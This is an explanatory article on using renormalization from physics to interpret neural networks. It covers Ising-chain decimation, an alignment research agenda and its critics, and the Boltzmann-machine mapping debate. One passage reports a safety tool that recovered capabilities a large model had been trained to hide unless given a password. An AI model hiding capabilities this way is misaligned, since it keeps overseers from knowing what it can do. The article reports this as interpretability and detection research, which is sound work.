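# Renormalization and coarse-graining as ways to interpret neural networks

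## Renormalization and the levels at which a network can be described

Renormalization is a method from physics for describing one system at a series of scales. At each step a physicist removes the finest remaining detail, finds the description that fits the coarser picture, and notes how it differs from the previous one. Since 2013 researchers have proposed that artificial neural networks, the systems behind current language models, do something similar when they learn. An early example is Pankaj Mehta and David Schwab's 2014 mapping between renormalization and a simple type of network, the Boltzmann machine. More recently some alignment researchers, who work on keeping AI systems to the aims of the people responsible for them, have taken up the idea as a way to look inside networks. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026)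 sets out an agenda for such tools.

Renormalization is attractive because people who study neural networks have good descriptions of them at a very coarse level and a very fine level, but no agreed way of getting from one to the other.

### The parts of a network

A network turns an input into an output through many simple arithmetic steps. *Weights* are the adjustable numbers in that arithmetic. A *neuron* multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. Neurons are arranged in *layers*, and each layer works on the output of the previous one. *Activations* are the neurons' output values, which vary with the network's input. The weights stay fixed once training ends. Training adjusts the weights to lower the *loss*, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are. For a language model, the loss measures how little probability the model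 gave to the *token* (a word or word fragment) that came next.

Most language models use a design known as the transformer. It holds one list of numbers for each token position, and every layer adds something to that list. Writing $h_\ell$ for the lists after layer $\ell$:

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

The Attn term comes from *attention heads*, which carry information from one token position to another. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) term comes from a block of ordinary neurons that processes each position separately. The running total $h$ is the *residual stream*. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that at any depth it equals the encoded input plus everything the heads and MLPs have added so far, which lets an analyst ask what a single head contributed. The equations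 leave out a normalization step, which complicates the sum a little. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) count 144 heads and MLPs in Pythia-1B, an open model with about a billion weights and 16 layers, each with eight heads and one MLP.

### Loss curves and circuits

The coarse level consists of aggregate statistics. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, observe that although researchers can record any weight or activation, the quantities that obey simple laws are mostly averages over many weights and many samples. Their leading example is the neural scaling law. Within one family of network designs, the final loss follows a power law in the computing power spent on training, the amount of data and the size of the network. Another example is the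 sharpness of the loss, which is its greatest curvature in any direction around the current weights. When researchers train a typical network on the whole dataset at once with step size $\eta$, the sharpness rises to about $2/\eta$ and then hovers there. These regularities are well established, although nobody can yet calculate the scaling exponents in advance for realistic networks.

Such laws leave out nearly everything about how a particular network performs a particular task. To explain that, researchers look for a *circuit*, which is a set of components, with the quantities they compute and pass on, that carries out an identified task. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) give an unusually complete example in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to zero, which left each neuron with only a few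 connections. In one task, the model had to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. The circuit they found for this task has 12 nodes (neurons, attention channels, or points of contact with the residual stream) and 9 edges (single nonzero weights). An early MLP layer produces two signals at the opening mark, one for the presence of a quotation mark and one whose sign gives its type. A later attention head uses the presence signal to find the mark and copies the type signal to the end of the text, where it determines the prediction.

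Intervention experiments support this explanation. When Gao and colleagues froze every node outside a circuit at its average activation, the network still did the task. When they instead froze only the few nodes inside the circuit, performance collapsed. They also used a second circuit to predict an error. This circuit estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text. The average gets diluted as the text grows, so the network should close long nested lists incorrectly. It did, and so did ordinary networks of similar ability without the enforced zeros.

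The comparison with ordinary networks also shows that two networks with the same training loss can be organized quite differently inside. Gao and colleagues found that, at equal loss, the sparse networks' circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those of dense networks.

The main problem with circuits is their size. Gao and colleagues needed about a day of a researcher's time to interpret each circuit by hand, and their sparse networks need 100 to 1,000 times the computing power of dense ones with comparable ability. They expect complex behaviour in more capable models to yield extremely large circuits even in the best case. Barez and colleagues add that most current methods trace the computation behind one specific token, whereas the behaviours people worry about unfold over many tokens. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), an extracted circuit can also be one of many subgraphs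 that do the same job, and a coarse evaluation hides the differences among them.

Simon and colleagues compare the two levels to physics and biology. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) lists single neurons, sparse features (patterns of activation that an auxiliary network extracts), circuits, and the geometry of whole populations of neurons as descriptions at different scales. A theory of how these levels relate would need two things that are still missing, a rule for passing from a finer description to a coarser one and some account of what is lost in doing so. Renormalization provides the rule in physics.

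### The renormalization step

A physicist starts with variables and *couplings*, numbers that fix how strongly the variables interact. Greenspan and colleagues break a renormalization step into two operations.

The first step, *coarse-graining*, requires ordering the variables from fine to coarse along a *scale axis* and choosing a *cutoff* on it. The physicist averages or sums over everything finer than the cutoff, which leaves fewer variables. *Rescaling* then re-expresses the remaining variables and their couplings in units suited to the new resolution, so that the new description can be compared with the old one and still gives the right values for *observables*, the measurable quantities of interest. In physics, the units of length and energy guide this operation. Networks have no such units, and Greenspan and colleagues concede that they don't know what principles would replace them.

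Repeating the step produces a sequence of couplings, the *renormalization group flow*. A *fixed point* is a description that the step leaves unchanged. Near a fixed point, a small change to the couplings is *relevant* if it grows from step to step, *irrelevant* if it shrinks, and *marginal* if, to a first approximation, it does neither. If most changes are irrelevant, systems that differ in many details have the same large-scale behaviour, which physicists call *universality*.

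Renormalization works best when interactions are *local*, meaning that each variable interacts directly only with its neighbours. A good scheme roughly preserves locality. Otherwise, the coarse description has many interactions between distant variables and may be no easier to use than the fine one.

### A chain of spins

The smallest complete example is the one-dimensional Ising model, a toy magnet. It is a row of *spins* $s_i$, each equal to $+1$ or $-1$, in which only neighbours interact. The probability of an arrangement is proportional to

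$$\exp\Big(K \sum_i s_i s_{i+1}\Big)$$

where the coupling $K$ is the strength of the interaction divided by the temperature. At $K = 0$ the spins are independent. At large $K$ neighbours nearly always agree.

MIT's *Position Space Renormalization Group*, a chapter of lecture notes, coarse-grains Ising spins by *decimation*, which keeps every second spin and sums over the rest. It uses decimation instead of averaging each pair of neighbours because the average can be $-1$, $0$ or $+1$, so the new variables would no longer be Ising spins. Many coarse-grainings are legitimate, and a physicist picks the one that gives the simplest result.

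Take one spin $s$ that is due for removal, between two survivors $a$ and $b$. Its two bonds contribute a factor $e^{Ks(a+b)}$. Summing over $s = +1$ and $s = -1$ gives $2\cosh K(a+b)$, which equals $2\cosh 2K$ when $a$ and $b$ agree and $2$ when they disagree. The coarse chain needs a direct bond between $a$ and $b$ with the same effect, so we look for a constant $A$ and a new coupling $K'$ such that

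$$A\,e^{K'} = 2\cosh 2K, \qquad A\,e^{-K'} = 2$$

Dividing one equation by the other gives $e^{2K'} = \cosh 2K$, or equivalently

$$\tanh K' = (\tanh K)^2$$

The constant $A$ is the same for every arrangement, so it doesn't affect their probabilities. Since each removed spin interacts only with two surviving spins, we can sum over all the removed spins at once without approximation. The result is another Ising chain with half as many spins. Rescaling here means taking the distance between neighbouring surviving spins as the new unit of length.

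Starting from $K = 1$:

| Steps taken | Spacing of survivors, in original units | $\tanh K$ | $K$ | Correlation length, in current spacings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.762 | 1.00 | 3.67 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.580 | 0.66 | 1.84 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.336 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.113 | 0.11 | 0.46 |

The correlation length is the distance over which spins remain noticeably aligned. It halves at each step because the unit of length doubles, but it stays at 3.67 in the original units.

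The chain has two fixed points. At $K = 0$ the spins are independent, and a small coupling shrinks to roughly its square at each step, so it is irrelevant there. At infinite $K$ all the spins agree, but any finite coupling moves away from that point. A strong coupling loses only about 0.35 per step, so a chain that starts at $K = 10$ needs 26 halvings to come down to $K = 1$. A weak magnetic field, which favours one direction for every spin, doubles with each step near the infinite-coupling fixed point, so it is relevant there. Without a field, every chain with finite coupling ends up at $K = 0$, which is a trivial form of universality. In two or more dimensions there is also a fixed point at finite coupling, where magnets, mixtures and gases with different microscopic make-up share the same power laws.

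Coarse-graining leaves the long-distance statistics of the surviving spins exactly unchanged, even though $K$ shrinks. TU Dresden's *Lehmann Tutorial* includes a problem in which students show that spins $n$ sites apart in the original chain have correlation $(\tanh K)^n$. For $K = 1$ and $n = 8$, this is 0.113. After three steps, which remove seven of every eight spins, the same two spins are neighbours with coupling 0.11, and their correlation is still 0.113. Details such as which way a removed spin pointed in a given arrangement can't be recovered from the coarse chain, but the new coupling includes the removed spins' effect on the survivors.

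Applying this to networks requires deciding when to stop coarse-graining. After many steps, the chain consists of independent coin flips, which describes it correctly at very long distances but is useless for most purposes. Greenspan and colleagues expect the same of a network that is coarse-grained indefinitely, and they propose stopping at the scale of the observable the analyst cares about.

The other is that the chain is an unusually simple case. *Real Space Renormalization Group for One-Dimensional Ising Chains* (Singh and Singh, 2024) extends decimation to couplings that alternate or follow a Fibonacci pattern, but still only on chains. On a square grid each removed spin has four neighbours, and summing over it gives $2\cosh K(a+b+c+d)$. That expression takes three different values, too many for a constant and one nearest-neighbour coupling to match, so the coarse grid acquires diagonal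 couplings and a coupling among four spins at once. Further steps add more couplings. One can drop some of them by hand, but then the observables are no longer exact, and MIT warns that most such approximations are uncontrolled, meaning that the size of the error is unknown. Since a neuron typically takes input from every neuron in the layer below, a network looks much more like the grid than the chain.

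### Five tests for a middle level

The chain gives a standard for judging any description of a network at a level between the loss curve and the circuit. It implies five tests, several of which are close to conditions that Greenspan and colleagues set for a useful scheme.

1. It should have far fewer variables than a circuit account of the same behaviour. The last words matter. Twelve nodes are very few, but they cover one task in a network that its makers designed to be readable.

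2. It should predict observables that played no part in fitting it. An analyst who fits a handful of numbers to the loss will usually reproduce the loss. In the chain, matching a single bond yields the correlations at every distance. The bracket circuit passes this test with its forecast about long lists, which a scaling law could never have supplied.

3. It should predict its own behaviour without the fine detail. Given the coarse variables at one layer or one moment, the analyst should be able to work out the coarse variables at the next without going back to the individual weights. Fernando Rosas and co-workers made a version of this precise in 2024: on their definition, which Greenspan and colleagues summarize, a coarse level is self-contained when information from finer scales would not improve its predictions of itself.

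4. It should be stable across training runs. Two networks with the same design and data but different random starting weights finish with different weights. If the coarse variables differ just as much, the description belongs to the run and says little about what that kind of training produces. Nothing guarantees that networks have the fixed points which would make such stability natural.

5. It should carry an error estimate for what it drops. For the surviving spins of the chain the error is zero. For a network the analyst needs at least a measured figure, and for safety purposes preferably a bound on how far the discarded detail can move the observable, the property that physicists call separation of scales.

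It is easy to pass one or two of these tests. The full list of weights predicts every output exactly but fails the first test. A scaling law has three variables and holds up well from one training run to the next, but it doesn't predict that a network will miscount brackets in a long list. Passing all the tests together is difficult because removing a variable to satisfy the first tends to increase the error in the fifth.

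## What alignment researchers want from renormalization

The proposal to use renormalization in AI safety came from PIBBSS, a research organization now called Principles of Intelligence. Physicists had already developed a theory of very wide neural networks using quantum field theory, their general framework for systems with many interacting parts, but few safety researchers could follow it. *Renormalization Redux*, a PIBBSS post from early 2025, argued that renormalization was worth bringing into AI safety. A network can get from input to output along a huge number of overlapping pathways, and proponents hoped renormalization would cancel the ones that amount to noise. The proposal involves no quantum effects, despite the framework's name.

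On 31 March 2025 Lauren Greenspan, a former high-energy physicist, published a roadmap and a call for collaborators, both developed with Dmitry Vaintrob and Lucas Teixeira. In the call, PIBBSS offered immediate support for two kinds of work. The first was studying toy networks in which researchers can check a renormalization account against a known answer. The second was finding better ways to extract *features*, the meaningful quantities inside a network, without specifying in advance what to look for. Safety guarantees and tests on large real-world systems would have to wait for the results.

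The three then wrote the February 2026 paper on "scale-aware interpretability" with nine others, several of them academic physicists. It is a research agenda and contains no new experiments. Greenspan and colleagues expect "a rich analogy rather than a strict correspondence" with physics. They mainly want to borrow its questions about which details matter at a given resolution and how much effect the rest can have. They do not claim that networks are renormalizable in the strict sense, which would require a few relevant parameters to shield large-scale behaviour from fine detail at every scale.

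### Coarse-graining by the network and by the analyst

Renormalization is *implicit* when the network itself does the coarse-graining, during training or while it processes an input, and *explicit* when an analyst coarse-grains the trained network to understand it.

Greenspan and colleagues' main example of the implicit kind is the diffusion model, a network that generates images by starting from noise and gradually removing it. Engineers train the network by adding more and more noise to real images and teaching it to predict a slightly less noisy version. The noise destroys textures and edges early on, while the overall composition survives much longer. Noise level is therefore a scale axis, and the relevant features of an image are those that remain predictable across many noise levels. Engineers choose the levels, but the network learns how to represent an image at each one. The parallel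 with physics is still imperfect. In physics the flow describes a whole statistical ensemble, whereas diffusion acts on individual samples. The denoising network also approximately undoes each step, which is impossible with decimation.

Language models are a harder case because nobody trains them to coarse-grain text. But they represent slowly changing things, such as the topic or who is speaking, as well as the grammar of the current phrase, so context length is one candidate for a scale axis. Other candidates come from the statistics of the network's internals, and Greenspan and colleagues warn that these may not agree with context length.

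With an explicit scheme, an analyst might group neurons into clusters and describe the network by what each cluster does. The analyst sets the resolution by choosing the number of clusters, but the clusters may not correspond to anything in the network's own computation. Greenspan and colleagues therefore want the explicit scheme to follow the implicit one. An analyst may choose a coarser description than the network's own, but shouldn't look for structure finer than the network has learned, because the tool would then be dividing up noise. PIBBSS regarded sparse autoencoders, the best-known tool for extracting features, as a rough first attempt at an explicit scheme, comparable to the ad hoc subtractions that physicists used before they had a theory of renormalization.

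Greenspan and colleagues acknowledge that there is far more research on implicit renormalization than on explicit renormalization. This is awkward for the agenda because a safety auditor would need an explicit tool.

### What a scheme takes in and gives back

The most useful part of the paper is a specification that any scheme should meet. A scheme takes in a set of features, a scale with a cutoff, and one or more observables. The features can be any quantities computed from the inputs, weights, activations or gradients (the slopes that guide training). Each observable has an *error budget*, the largest change in it that the analyst will tolerate. The scheme returns a smaller set of effective features, ranked by relevance, and bounds on the influence of whatever it dropped.

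The Ising chain fully meets this specification. The right-hand column of the table shows what meeting it would mean for one of Greenspan and colleagues' suggestions, which is to split a network's function into *kernel eigenmodes*. These are independent patterns over inputs, each with an eigenvalue that measures how easily the network learns that pattern.

| | Ising chain, one decimation step | Network split into kernel eigenmodes |
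|---|---|---|
| Features | All the spins | All the modes |
| Scale and cutoff | Distance; twice the current spacing | Eigenvalue; a point where the eigenvalues drop sharply |
| Observable and error budget | Correlations of surviving spins; zero | For example, next-token prediction; chosen by the analyst |
| Effective features | Every second spin, with coupling $K'$ | The modes above the cutoff |
| Ordering by relevance | None needed, since the spins are alike | By eigenvalue, to a first approximation |
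| Bound on what was dropped | Zero, by exact calculation | Still to be proved or measured |

The last row matters most for safety. Greenspan and colleagues complain that current interpretability tools aim for accurate reconstruction or for readability, and guarantee nothing about what they miss. Write $z$ for the effective features, $u$ for the discarded detail and $X$ for the observable. Separation of scales, the property they want, is then

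$$|X(z,u) - X(z,u')| \le \varepsilon$$

for any two settings $u$ and $u'$ of the discarded detail within some allowed range, where $\varepsilon$ is the error budget. If this held for an observable that tracks some dangerous behaviour, nothing hidden in the fine detail could shift that observable by more than $\varepsilon$. An average over typical inputs would give no such assurance, because the behaviour could be rare. Greenspan and colleagues think a weaker, probabilistic version is more attainable, and they expect rigorous results only in toy models at first.

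Relevance in this scheme always depends on the observable. A feature can matter for one behaviour and be negligible for another, so an analyst who picks the wrong observable may get a valid bound on a quantity other than the one that matters. One commenter on *Renormalization Redux* thought this was the central difficulty, arguing that we have no principled way to decide what matters by looking only inside a network. The nearest substitute is the effect on the predicted tokens, but a model that goes off topic and then returns has changed many tokens without any consequence. The 2026 specification makes the observable an input, which is sensible, but the analyst still has to decide what matters. PIBBSS had conceded in its call that concepts such as deception would need better definitions before anyone could ask whether they separate from finer features at some scale.

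### Two things to build

Greenspan and colleagues model their plan on a recent success. In 2022, researchers at the AI company Anthropic trained tiny networks on artificial data to study how a network can store more features than it has neurons. Less than a year later, that work had led researchers to adopt sparse autoencoders as a practical tool. The new agenda calls for a similar study of simple networks, followed by a practical tool based on it.

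The *toy model of renormalization* would be a small, controlled setting that yields a hypothesis about how features combine and depend on scale. Greenspan and colleagues expect to build it by training networks on synthetic data with a known hierarchy, so that they can compare what a network learns with that hierarchy. The *general renormalization tool* would then apply the hypothesis to real models. Sparse autoencoders are meant to find a network's atomic parts, whereas this tool would produce a description at whatever resolution the analyst selects. Greenspan and colleagues mention several possible starting points, including coarse-graining a graph of activations as if it were a lattice of spins, but don't develop any of them. They also warn that the tool might take too much compute to run on the largest models.

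Greenspan and colleagues list four possible reasons why a network's performance might fall sharply when someone uses such a tool to discard its small-scale components. The scale axis may not match the network's own hierarchy. The cutoff may be in the wrong place. The measure of relevance may leave out detail that the computation depends on. Or the analyst may have dropped a *dangerously irrelevant* feature. In physics, this term describes a quantity that shrinks under coarse-graining but still affects large-scale behaviour, so setting it to zero can change the whole flow.

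This last case is the most worrying for safety, because discarding the feature could be a mistake even if the scheme ranks it correctly by its own criteria. All four faults can also show up as the same drop in performance, and the paper gives no procedure for telling them apart. An analyst can nearly always respond to a failure by trying another axis or cutoff, so a bad result is evidence against one scheme but only weak evidence against the programme. A test is informative only if the analyst chooses the axis and cutoff beforehand.

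### The objections

A reader who commented on the 2025 roadmap was interested in the idea but doubted that it would work. The commenter pointed out that renormalization is little help in inferring fine-scale mechanisms from coarse laws, since many different mechanisms can produce the same laws. Large networks probably go through a great many phase transitions (abrupt changes, like water freezing), with no single one that turns a harmless network into a dangerous one. Many important changes may not involve a phase transition. Some designs also seem poorly suited to the method. A full attention layer, for example, can mix information from any part of the text, at any scale.

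Greenspan replied that the group wanted to map the descriptions that fit a network in different regimes, much as high-energy physicists map the theories that hold at different energies, and did not intend to run renormalization backwards. Greenspan agreed that an analyst could coarse-grain a network in many ways, and noted that the same is true of materials. Understanding one interesting phase transition, such as the change from memorizing examples to generalizing from them, is worthwhile even if there are many others, Greenspan said, and a theory of the rest can build on well-understood special cases. Greenspan accepted that attention would make the theory non-local with respect to the input, but thought this would only change the type of renormalization required. Networks have no natural measure of distance, so what counts as local depends on the measure one picks.

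The answer about phase transitions seems adequate, and the 2026 paper goes further by allowing that gradual changes may matter just as much. The answer about attention is weaker. Locality keeps a coarse description small, and Greenspan and colleagues themselves warn that a badly chosen notion of distance could make the result cryptic. They suggest neighbouring tokens, links in a graph of the data, or similarity as measured by a kernel, but they don't show that attention is short-ranged in any of these. The many-to-one problem also matters in practice, because an auditor can't use a coarse description to tell a safe network from an unsafe one if both have the same description. The chosen observables must therefore include something on which the two networks differ.

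Even supporters disagreed about basics. Ari Brill, later one of the paper's authors, asked whether the roadmap had the direction of the flow backwards. Under *Renormalization Redux*, a field theorist asked what acts as the *regulator* in a network and what justifies it. In field theory, a regulator is a device, often an energy cutoff, that removes the part of a calculation physicists don't trust. They then adjust the theory's constants until the predictions no longer depend on where the cutoff lies. The field theorist's question had no answer yet. The reply was that physicists who work with lattices have great freedom in how they group variables, and that finding the right scales for networks was the main point of the post.

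Another commenter asked whether field theory, given chemical measurements from every point in a tiger's body, could be used to learn anything about its cells and tissues, not just overall averages. The reply compared networks to metals with impurities. A physicist can treat the nearest few impurities individually and coarse-grain only the distant ones into background noise. Similarly, to explain a particular behaviour of a network, a researcher would describe a few circuits in full and replace the rest with a renormalized background. This is the clearest statement in the early discussion of how a middle level might work. It was only a hope at the time, and the reply cited no example of anyone doing it.

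### What the programme has produced

In 2026 the organization turned the effort into a research division called PIRAMID. Principles of Intelligence's *Introducing PIRAMID* says the theory team aims for a statistical description that is coarse enough to be regular and fine enough to reveal mechanisms. The other two teams, led by Andrew Mack and Brill, work on interpretability tools and on synthetic data. The division is now organized around statistical physics in general rather than renormalization in particular.

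The work closest to the specification uses the *empirical neural tangent kernel*, which measures how strongly a training step on one input would change the network's output on another. PIRAMID tested it on small networks trained to do modular addition (clock arithmetic), which are already known to compute with waves of particular frequencies. The kernel's leading eigenmodes lined up with those waves, and deleting the corresponding directions in the weights hurt accuracy far more than deleting an equal number at random. In Gemma-3-270M, a small language model, the kernel's directions matched known grammatical features better than a standard statistical method did. These experiments supply a reduced set of features and an ordering. The deletion test shows that the retained directions matter, but the specification also requires evidence that the discarded ones don't.

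PIRAMID has also made progress towards the toy model. Its synthetic data consist of branching clusters of widely varying size, in which a tree of hidden variables determines the correct answer for each point. The team trained a network on these data and found that a linear formula could recover the hidden variables more accurately from the network's activations than from the raw input. The advantage was smaller for variables that govern larger branches, presumably because coarse structure is already easy to see in the input. So the hierarchy can be read from the activations, but the experiment doesn't show that the network discards any of it.

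The most striking practical result comes from PIRAMID's tools team, which searches for small changes to a network's weights that have a large effect on its behaviour. With fewer than 64 prompts, the method recovered 85% of the performance that a 70-billion-parameter model had been trained to hide unless the prompt contained a password. The method has little to do with coarse-graining. It finds individual directions without attempting a complete description, so it has no cutoff and no discarded remainder to bound. The team has also designed a network with sparse activations that needs roughly five to ten times the training data of a dense one. This overhead is much smaller than that of Gao and colleagues' sparse transformers, but most of the network's weights are nonzero, unlike theirs.

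None of the work that PIRAMID describes includes a bound on discarded detail, and the general tool is still only a plan. Other researchers are also moving away from complete explanations. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reported on 3 December that Anthropic's team had shifted its main effort from fully explaining networks to safety work likely to produce results within 18 months, along with research that describes models at different levels of abstraction.

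## The mapping between renormalization and Boltzmann machines

One of the earliest proposals was that a layered network implicitly renormalizes its data, coarse-graining them as it learns. In 2013 Cédric Bény compared renormalization with learning in layered networks and, according to the review *Machine Learning for Quantum Matter* (2020), turned MERA, a renormalization scheme for quantum systems, into a learning algorithm for a layered probabilistic model. A year later, in *An exact mapping between the Variational Renormalization Group and Deep Learning*, Mehta and Schwab (2014) claimed an exact correspondence between renormalization and a type of network that engineers already used.

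### Two ways of adding hidden spins

The network is the restricted Boltzmann machine. It has a layer of visible spins $v_i$, which hold the data (for instance, the black and white pixels of an image), and a layer of hidden spins $h_j$. Every visible spin connects to every hidden spin, and "restricted" means that there are no connections within a layer. The machine assigns each joint arrangement an energy and a probability:

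$$E(v,h) = -\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,v_i h_j - \sum_i c_i v_i - \sum_j b_j h_j, \qquad p(v,h) = \frac{e^{-E(v,h)}}{Z}$$

The weights are $w_{ij}$, the biases $b_j$ and $c_i$ make one direction more likely for each spin, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. For a given arrangement of the visible spins, the average value of $h_j$ is $\tanh(\sum_i w_{ij} v_i + b_j)$, so a hidden spin behaves much like a noisy neuron.

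Training is unsupervised, meaning the examples have no labels. It adjusts the weights so that $p(v)$, the machine's distribution over the visible spins after summing over the hidden ones, matches the data distribution $P(v)$ as closely as possible. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\sum_v P(v)\log[P(v)/p(v)]$, measures the mismatch and is zero only when the two distributions agree. Engineers can't calculate its gradient exactly for a large machine, so they approximate it with contrastive divergence. To build a deep network, they train one machine, use its hidden spins as data to train a second, and repeat for each further layer.

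Leo Kadanoff's variational renormalization, a method from the 1970s, also introduces hidden spins. It starts from physical spins with a known energy function $H(v)$, so that their probability is proportional to $e^{-H(v)}$. The physicist adds a smaller number of new spins $h$, ties them to the old ones through an operator $T(v,h)$ with adjustable parameters, and sums over the old spins. What remains is an energy function $H'$ for the new spins alone:

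$$e^{-H'(h)} = \sum_v e^{T(v,h)-H(v)}$$

For example, $T$ might make each new spin follow the majority of a two-by-two block of old ones. The coarse-graining is exact if

$$\sum_h e^{T(v,h)} = 1 \quad \text{for every } v$$

This *trace condition* makes $e^{T}$ the probability of $h$ given $v$, so the weight of each fine arrangement is divided among the coarse ones without loss or double counting. Physicists usually can't find a manageable $T$ that satisfies it, so they instead choose the parameters that bring the *free energies* of the two systems as close together as possible. A system's free energy is minus the logarithm of the sum of $e^{-H}$ over all its arrangements.

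Mehta and Schwab connect the two constructions by setting

$$T(v,h) = H(v) - E(v,h)$$

where $H$ is now the energy function that describes the data. Substituting this into Kadanoff's formula gives $e^{-H'(h)} = \sum_v e^{-E(v,h)}$. The right-hand side is the machine's own distribution over its hidden spins, apart from the constant $Z$. The coarse-grained system and the hidden layer therefore have the same energy function. The trace condition becomes $\sum_h e^{-E(v,h)} = e^{-H(v)}$, which holds when the machine reproduces the data distribution perfectly.

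### What the mapping proves

The algebra is correct, but it proves less than the paper's title suggests. When we substitute for $T$, the data's energy $H$ cancels, so the hidden layer matches the "coarse-grained" system whatever the weights are, trained or random. Mehta and Schwab have shown that one can write both procedures in the same form, but not that training finds a good coarse-graining.

A perfectly trained machine satisfies the trace condition, but this does not show that it performs renormalization, because the condition constrains only the visible spins. Many different hidden layers can reproduce the same data, and the condition does not favour those that keep long-distance structure. *Is Deep Learning a Renormalization Group Flow?* (de Mello Koch, de Mello Koch and Cheng, 2020) constructs examples that satisfy Mehta and Schwab's equations but perform no renormalization.

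Mehta and Schwab also design a network by hand for the Ising chain. Its hidden spins sit between visible ones and connect to them with the chain's coupling $K$, so the connected spins of the two layers form a zigzag copy of the original chain. Summing over the visible spins in that copy is ordinary decimation, which gives the hidden spins the correct new coupling $K'$. However, half of the visible spins connect to nothing, which Mehta and Schwab acknowledge as an important shortcoming.

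Suppose we fix this by requiring the machine to reproduce every visible spin of a chain with coupling 1. One hidden spin for each bond is enough, connected to the two visible spins at its ends with strength 1.34, because $(\tanh 1.34)^2 = \tanh 1$. Summing over the hidden spins then gives exactly the right visible chain. But the arrangement is symmetrical, so summing over the visible spins also leaves the hidden ones with a coupling of 1, whereas decimation would have lowered it to 0.66. A chain with free ends has one fewer hidden spin than visible spins, so it meets the requirement in Kadanoff's scheme for fewer hidden spins. Yet stacking ten such layers would hardly shorten the chain and would leave the coupling at 1.

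### The two-dimensional experiment

Mehta and Schwab's evidence about training comes from the Ising model on a square grid. They sampled arrangements of 40 × 40 spins slightly above the critical temperature, where the correlation length becomes infinite. They then trained a stack of Boltzmann machines with layers of 1,600, 400, 100 and 25 spins. A penalty on the weights discouraged each hidden spin from connecting to too many others.

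To see what a hidden spin had learned, they multiplied the weight matrices together down to the visible layer and drew the result as a 40 × 40 picture. Each hidden spin depended on a compact patch of the grid. Patches were about the same size within a layer and grew from one layer to the next, as they do when a physicist repeatedly merges blocks of spins. Reconstructions from the 25 top spins also kept the large-scale appearance of individual samples.

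The compact patches are a real finding, because the training setup did not specify which spins were neighbours, and the penalty favoured few connections without requiring them to be close together. But neighbouring spins are strongly correlated near the critical temperature, so almost any method that has to summarize the grid with few connections would probably group neighbours. Renormalization makes more specific predictions about how the couplings change from layer to layer, which Mehta and Schwab did not test for the grid.

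### The exchange with Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick

The best-known criticism appeared in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* (Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick, 2016). In the first draft, Lin and Tegmark argued that a transformation can preserve the free energy without preserving the distribution. Their counterexample takes a system with energy $H(x)$, adds an arbitrary disturbance $D(x)$, and attaches a second system $x'$ that doesn't interact with the first:

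$$H(x,x') = H(x) + D(x) + H(x') + \text{constant}$$

A suitable constant restores the original free energy, but $x$ now follows the disturbed energy $H + D$, so its probabilities are wrong.

Schwab and Mehta (2016), in *Comment on "Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?"*, replied that they entirely agreed and had never claimed otherwise. Their mapping relies on the trace condition, which is much stronger than equality of free energies, and the counterexample violates it. They blamed a misprint in the 2014 paper, which joined the two conditions with "if and only if" although the trace condition implies equal free energies and not the reverse. They also quoted a warning by Kadanoff and co-workers that a good value for the free energy doesn't guarantee good values for its derivatives, which are usually what physicists want.

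The final version of the criticism accepts this clarification but argues that Kadanoff's procedure, in practice, still minimizes the mismatch in free energy, not the violation of the trace condition. Mehta and Schwab had themselves noted in 2014 that physicists and engineers minimize different things. The criticism also argues that satisfying the trace condition isn't enough to make something a renormalization, because any two systems that don't interact satisfy it.

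Schwab and Mehta were right about the counterexample, but I think their critics are right on the larger question because the trace condition doesn't determine what the hidden spins should keep. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a prior choice about which features matter. A physicist makes that choice in advance, usually picking macroscopic features such as the magnetization, but an unsupervised learner has only raw data and isn't told what counts as noise. They conclude that renormalization is a special case of supervised learning, not unsupervised learning.

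That conclusion is too strong. Lin and colleagues themselves describe MERA, the scheme Bény used, as an unsupervised method that produces a renormalization flow because of its special built-in structure. A learner needs some criterion of relevance, but the criterion need not come from labels.

### Testing trained machines

Iso, Shiba and Yokoo (2018), in *Scale-invariant Feature Extraction of Neural Network and Renormalization Group Flow*, looked for an actual flow. They trained Boltzmann machines with hidden layers of between 16 and 400 spins on 1,000 arrangements of a 10 × 10 Ising grid at each of 25 temperatures from 0 to 6. They then repeatedly passed arrangements from the visible layer to the hidden layer and back. After each round trip, a separate network, trained with labels, estimated the temperature of the result.

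Under renormalization, the temperature moves away from its critical value of about 2.27. A grid that starts slightly above this value looks hotter at each step, and one that starts slightly below it looks colder. In the trained machines, the temperature instead moved towards the critical value from both sides.

This disagreement is striking, but the experiment doesn't directly test Mehta and Schwab's proposal. Their proposal concerns what happens from one layer to the next, whereas each round trip in the experiment returns to a grid of 100 spins, so the number of variables stays the same. Iso and colleagues point out that the flow also depends on the temperatures in the training data. The experiment is evidence about what a machine reconstructs, and it shows that using a trained machine repeatedly does not produce a renormalization flow.

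De Mello Koch and colleagues measured correlations between spins at different distances, which are more sensitive than averages over a whole pattern and follow known power laws at the critical temperature. Their machines had between 100 and 1,024 visible spins and between 81 and 256 hidden ones. The patterns from the round-trip flow agreed with those from renormalization on the largest scales but differed at short distances. The team also compared a single machine with a single renormalization step, using correlations between visible and hidden spins. These correlations showed signs of block-like coarse-graining, which strengthens the evidence from Mehta and Schwab's pictures. However, the temperature again behaved differently than it does under renormalization.

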